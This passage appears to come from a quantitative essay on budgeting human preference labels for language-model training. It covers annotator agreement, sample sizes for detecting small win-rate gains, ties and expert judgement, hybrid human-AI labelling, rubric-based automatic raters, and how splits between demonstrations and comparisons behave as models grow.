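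In Llama 2's final human tests, too, raters agreed least when the two models had similar win rates, as with the largest Llama 2 model and ChatGPT, and most when one model was clearly better. Agreement scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. So agreement depends on the difference in quality between the two responses, which can still be large for two otherwise excellent responses if one contains a serious mistake.

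There is only weak evidence that annotators generally agree less about the outputs of stronger models. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a study of Persian idioms, had two native speakers mark each model's outputs as correct, incorrect or hallucinated. The researchers argue that stronger models make subtler errors, which people find harder to agree on. In one task, the annotators agreed on 94% of the outputs from Qwen3-235B, which hallucinated more, and on 91.5% of those from GPT-4.1. But agreement corrected for chance was higher for GPT-4.1 (0.84) than for Qwen (0.58).

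Small improvements also make testing more expensive. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the number of untied verdicts needed for a 90% chance of detecting that one model is better:

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

Here *p* is the better model's win rate. Testing a new version that wins 60% of comparisons requires about 263 labels, one that wins 55% requires about 1,050, and one that wins 52% requires nearly 6,600. That last test would use 11% of a 60,000-label budget before the developer had collected any training data. Such close contests are common in some fields. On a platform for comparing code, Lee found that 41% of comparisons had a win rate between 40% and 60%.

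Collecting more verdicts on some types of prompt and fewer on others usually doesn't help. Lee proves that if every type is about equally informative, no division does much better in the worst case than following the natural mix of prompts. If the difference between the models is concentrated in a few types, a developer can use a small first round to find them and collect the remaining verdicts on those types. A developer who has worked on one weakness, such as long calculations, probably already knows which types to test.

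### Ties, tastes and hidden flaws

When annotators split evenly on a pair, the developer needs to know why before buying more labels.

| Cause of an even split | The same person judges again | Experts judge with more time or tools | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The responses are equally good | Often changes their verdict | Still split | Skip the comparison |
| People want different things | Usually repeats their verdict | Still split | Keep each person's verdict |
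| One response has a hidden flaw | May change or repeat their verdict | Agree much more often | Pay for expertise, time or assistance |

People use ties sensibly. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that Chatbot Arena voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions of the same model, compared with 35% between unrelated models. The remaining votes between versions were more one-sided than expected, as if the difference in the models' scores were 37% larger. Including the ties reduced this figure to 21%.

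If two successive versions of a policy differ in score by 0.5, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the better one wins 62% of untied votes. A difference 37% larger raises this to 66% and makes each untied vote about 80% more informative. This more than offsets the extra ties, so annotators should be free to declare a tie and move on.

In other cases, annotators disagree because their tastes differ. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, the seven annotators who compared stories agreed barely more than half the time. One preferred the reasoning models' stories in 70–80% of comparisons on most qualities, while another preferred them overall in only 37%. For six of the seven, overall preferences matched their judgments on at least one quality, such as engagement, much more often than chance would explain.

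The researchers conclude that people weighed the qualities differently. That is plausible, but someone who has already decided which story is better may also rate its individual qualities higher. Asking the same people again after a few days would be a better test. If their tastes are stable, the labels are useful for learning what each person likes, though almost no use for finding one ranking that everyone shares.

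Scoring responses separately can also hide a real difference between them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an AI judge that scored responses separately gave identical scores to 67% of pairs. The researchers then took 3,662 tied pairs in which their reference measure rated one response higher, and asked the judge directly which was better. It chose one 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Human annotators who score responses on a coarse scale may produce false ties in the same way.

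A pilot study can show whether experts are worth their price. Suppose two ordinary annotators and two experts each judge the same 200 close comparisons. If their errors are independent, ordinary annotators who are right 60% of the time will agree on 52% of the pairs, and experts who are right 80% of the time will agree on 68%. The gap of 16 points has a standard error of about 5, so this pilot would probably detect it. At these accuracies, an expert's label would be worth nine times as much as an ordinary one.

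Two annotators can still agree on the wrong response if both overlook the same false claim, so the developer should check some of the verdicts from the pilot against sources or working code.

Skipping true ties is hard because the developer has to identify them before anyone reads the responses. A reward model can help only if it is up to date. In *CharacterFlywheel*, reward models were right only 50–55% of the time on later, unseen batches of interactive conversations, which is close to guessing. A developer who filtered pairs with such an outdated model would discard useful comparisons along with the ties.

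### Longer work and more expensive labels

Judging professional work can take far longer than the minute per label assumed for everyday requests. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on tasks from many occupations, experts took over an hour on average to compare finished pieces of work. At that rate, a budget of 1,000 hours would allow fewer than 1,000 comparisons, instead of 60,000 at one minute each.

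Even with all that time, the experts agreed in only 71% of cases, slightly less than the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's much simpler material. If errors are independent, this implies an accuracy of about 82%, which makes each label worth 0.42 of a perfect one. At that rate, 1,000 hours would yield less information than 420 perfect labels.

*GDPval* measures the cost of one kind of work, not how costs rise as a model improves. The best evidence of a trend within a single project is the increasing length of Llama 2's responses. At a reading speed of 240 words a minute, two average responses would have taken about 60 seconds to read in the first batch and 97 in the last. The number of messages per conversation hardly differed between those two batches, so longer messages account for most of the growth.

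The two-stage rule shows how this affects the balance between prompts and comparisons. The examples below keep the earlier variance ratio of 4.

| Type of work | Time to prepare a prompt | Time per comparison | Best number of comparisons per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert question with short answers | 16 minutes | 4 minutes | 4 |
| Expert question with very long answers | 16 minutes | 64 minutes | 1 |
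| Professional task with supporting files | 256 minutes | 64 minutes | 4 |

If only the judging gets slower, the developer should cover more prompts with fewer comparisons on each. If prompts also get more expensive at the same rate, the balance doesn't change. Prompts probably do get more expensive, since easy ones no longer reveal a strong model's weaknesses. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says Meta made its prompts more complex after each round to target areas where the model lagged. More disagreement between annotators also favours more comparisons per prompt. If the variance ratio doubled to 8, the best number in the last row would rise from 4 to between 5 and 6.

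At 82% accuracy, labelling a comparison three times is worthwhile only if preparing it uses more of the budget than about two labels. If each label takes an hour, preparation must take more than about two hours. A task that takes a professional half a day to assemble could meet this threshold, though comparing new responses to the same task may be a better use of the budget.

Asking graders for more detail adds proportionally less time when each grade takes longer. *GDPval*'s experts also explained their choices. A five-minute explanation would add about 8% to an hour of grading, but would make a one-minute label take six times as long. It is still unclear how much written explanations improve training on professional work.

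Asghari and colleagues expect responses to become too complex for people to compare without help. They suggest having an AI system explain why one response is better, so that a person only has to check the explanation. Suppose this cut the time per label from 60 minutes to 15 but lowered accuracy from 82% to 75%. An hour would then yield four labels worth 1.0 in total, instead of one worth about 0.42. However, a persuasive but wrong explanation could mislead every annotator in the same way.

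### Comparisons that machines can judge

A developer can save human time by sending some comparisons to an AI annotator. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, describes a method for deciding which ones, developed at the Allen Institute for AI:

1. Collect labels from both people and GPT-4 on the more than 10,000 comparisons in MultiPref.
2. Build datasets with different mixtures of the two, train a reward model on each and measure its score on RewardBench.
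3. Fit a regression that predicts the score from the kinds of comparison that people labelled. These are defined by features such as the length of the prompt and the similarity of the responses.
4. Use the regression to predict the scores of many new mixtures, and choose the best.

The best mixture, which kept about 37% of the human labels and used GPT-4's labels for the rest, beat the fully human dataset on RewardBench. If a human label costs a dollar and an AI label a cent, labeling 10,000 comparisons this way would cost about $3,760 instead of $10,000.

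The first developer to do this saves no human labels, because fitting the regression requires them for all the comparisons. The saving comes from applying the fitted regression to later data, and Miranda reports similar results on other datasets. The 37% figure also depends on the benchmark and on GPT-4's abilities in 2024. A stronger AI annotator might reduce the number of human labels needed, while a benchmark that better reflected people's tastes might increase it.

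Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern, not on the hardest comparisons. Miranda suggests that simple prompts don't need people, while very complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for a model. Those prompts may need expertise or tools that the crowdworkers didn't have.

More recent evidence supports giving the clear cases to machines. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each response and were unanimous on about a quarter of them. An AI judge matched people best on these responses, scoring 0.93 out of 1 when it gave a two-way verdict and 0.63 when it used a finer rating scale. But checking for unanimity takes five human labels per response, so a developer has to use features that software can measure in advance to decide which responses to send to people.

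Sending easy comparisons to machines can also make human annotators look less accurate. Suppose people are right on 90% of easy comparisons and 60% of hard ones, and there are equal numbers of each. Their average accuracy is 75%, but it falls to 60% once machines take the easy half, even though the annotators are as careful as before. Part of any fall in agreement on a developer's recent data may therefore come from changes in which comparisons people judge.

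People are also increasingly checking automatic raters. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on professional tasks, breaks each task into pass-or-fail criteria. Human experts agreed with each other on 99.8% of these verdicts, so a second person's label adds almost no information. An automatic rater agreed with the experts 96.2% of the time.

The disagreement may have moved to the choice of criteria. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts wrote their own rubrics, or scoring guides, with about 11 criteria each, and scored answers before they saw the automatic rubrics and scores. Only 46.7% of pairs of human scores were within ten percentage points of each other, and the automatic scores were that close to human ones 40% of the time. The experts still found all the automatic rubrics at least mainly acceptable. With rubrics, a second expert's time is probably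 better spent reviewing the criteria than repeating the pass-or-fail verdicts.

Checking an automatic rater takes relatively few human verdicts. If the rater agrees with people about 96% of the time, 400 verdicts are enough to measure that rate with a standard error of one percentage point. The developer would need new verdicts whenever the model or the kind of task changed much, but even ten such checks would take only 4,000. *GDPval* used expert comparisons differently, to train an automatic grader, which agreed with experts 66% of the time.

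These examples all concern testing. They show that people can validate rubrics and automatic raters, but they do not show how developers now divide human labels between validation and training.

### Smaller gains for larger models

If a strong model gains little from feedback, it can't lose much from a poor division of the budget. Hou and colleagues trained policies of different sizes with the same 32-billion-parameter reward model and measured the improvement on three tests of maths, coding and science. The average gain fell from 4.4 points for a policy with 9 billion parameters to 1.9 points for one with 200 billion. If a bad division wasted a tenth of the gain, the smaller policy would lose 0.44 points and the larger one 0.19.

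Part of the decline could be because the larger policy had less room to improve. The smaller policy averaged about 32% on these tests before reinforcement learning, so its gain removed 6.5% of its errors. The larger policy's gain of 1.9 points would have removed the same share only if it had started at about 71%, which seems unlikely for a model from 2024.

Hou and colleagues suspect errors in the reward model. That would have the opposite implication for the budget, because a large policy would need better labels to keep improving. The experiment can't settle this, since it didn't vary how the developer allocated the labels.

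Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, varied a different division of the budget, between demonstrations (example answers for the model to imitate) and data for a second stage of training. In most runs, the second stage was DPO on comparisons. They tried five splits, from no demonstrations to only demonstrations, on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The tasks were maths, following instructions, summarisation and helpfulness, and the data came from existing human and machine-generated datasets.

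A split counted as near-optimal if its score was within a chosen percentage of the best score. With a tolerance of 10% and models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, near-optimal splits covered 55–75% of the possible range on most tasks. This near-optimal share generally grew with model size. With more than 5,000 examples, the differences between splits also shrank as the budget grew.

However, a percentage tolerance allows a larger loss for a better model. A 5% tolerance allows a loss of 2 points if the best score is 40, and 4 points if the best score is 80. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a tolerance of the same number of points for every model size. The widening largely remained for the Qwen models but weakened for Llama. On maths, it reversed, and only one of the five splits was within the tolerance for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers describe the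 widening as an effect of the fixed percentage tolerance, and don't conclude that larger models are less sensitive to the split.

Some wide ranges also reflect a lack of progress, since nearly all splits count as near-optimal when none helps much. On helpfulness, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 2.0 before training and only about 2.3 after it.

The study's practical advice is to try the five splits on a small model, then use the middle of its near-optimal range for the large one. With a tolerance of 5%, this gave a near-optimal split for the larger model in 94.3% of cases. But testing the two extreme splits requires a full budget of demonstrations and a full budget of comparisons, so a developer planning to buy 15,000 examples would have to obtain 30,000. The method saves computing time, but it saves annotation only if the developer already has similar data or uses simulated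 labels.

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models of only one size. Their projection that exploration will save a larger share of labels as the number of labels grows therefore doesn't cover larger models, although it seems to suggest the opposite trend. Oh and colleagues attribute the lack of any gain from active selection to strong starting models, but they tested no models above 7 billion parameters.

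A method can also save more labels while improving the model less. Suppose ten times as many labels would raise the win rate by 2 points early in training but by only half a point later. With the same budget, a method that saves 90% of the labels would then add 2 points early and half a point later. Even if the later saving grew to 99%, the method would add only one point, assuming each tenfold increase in labels still added half a point. Careful division could therefore remain a good way to cut annotation costs even when it hardly improves the final model.
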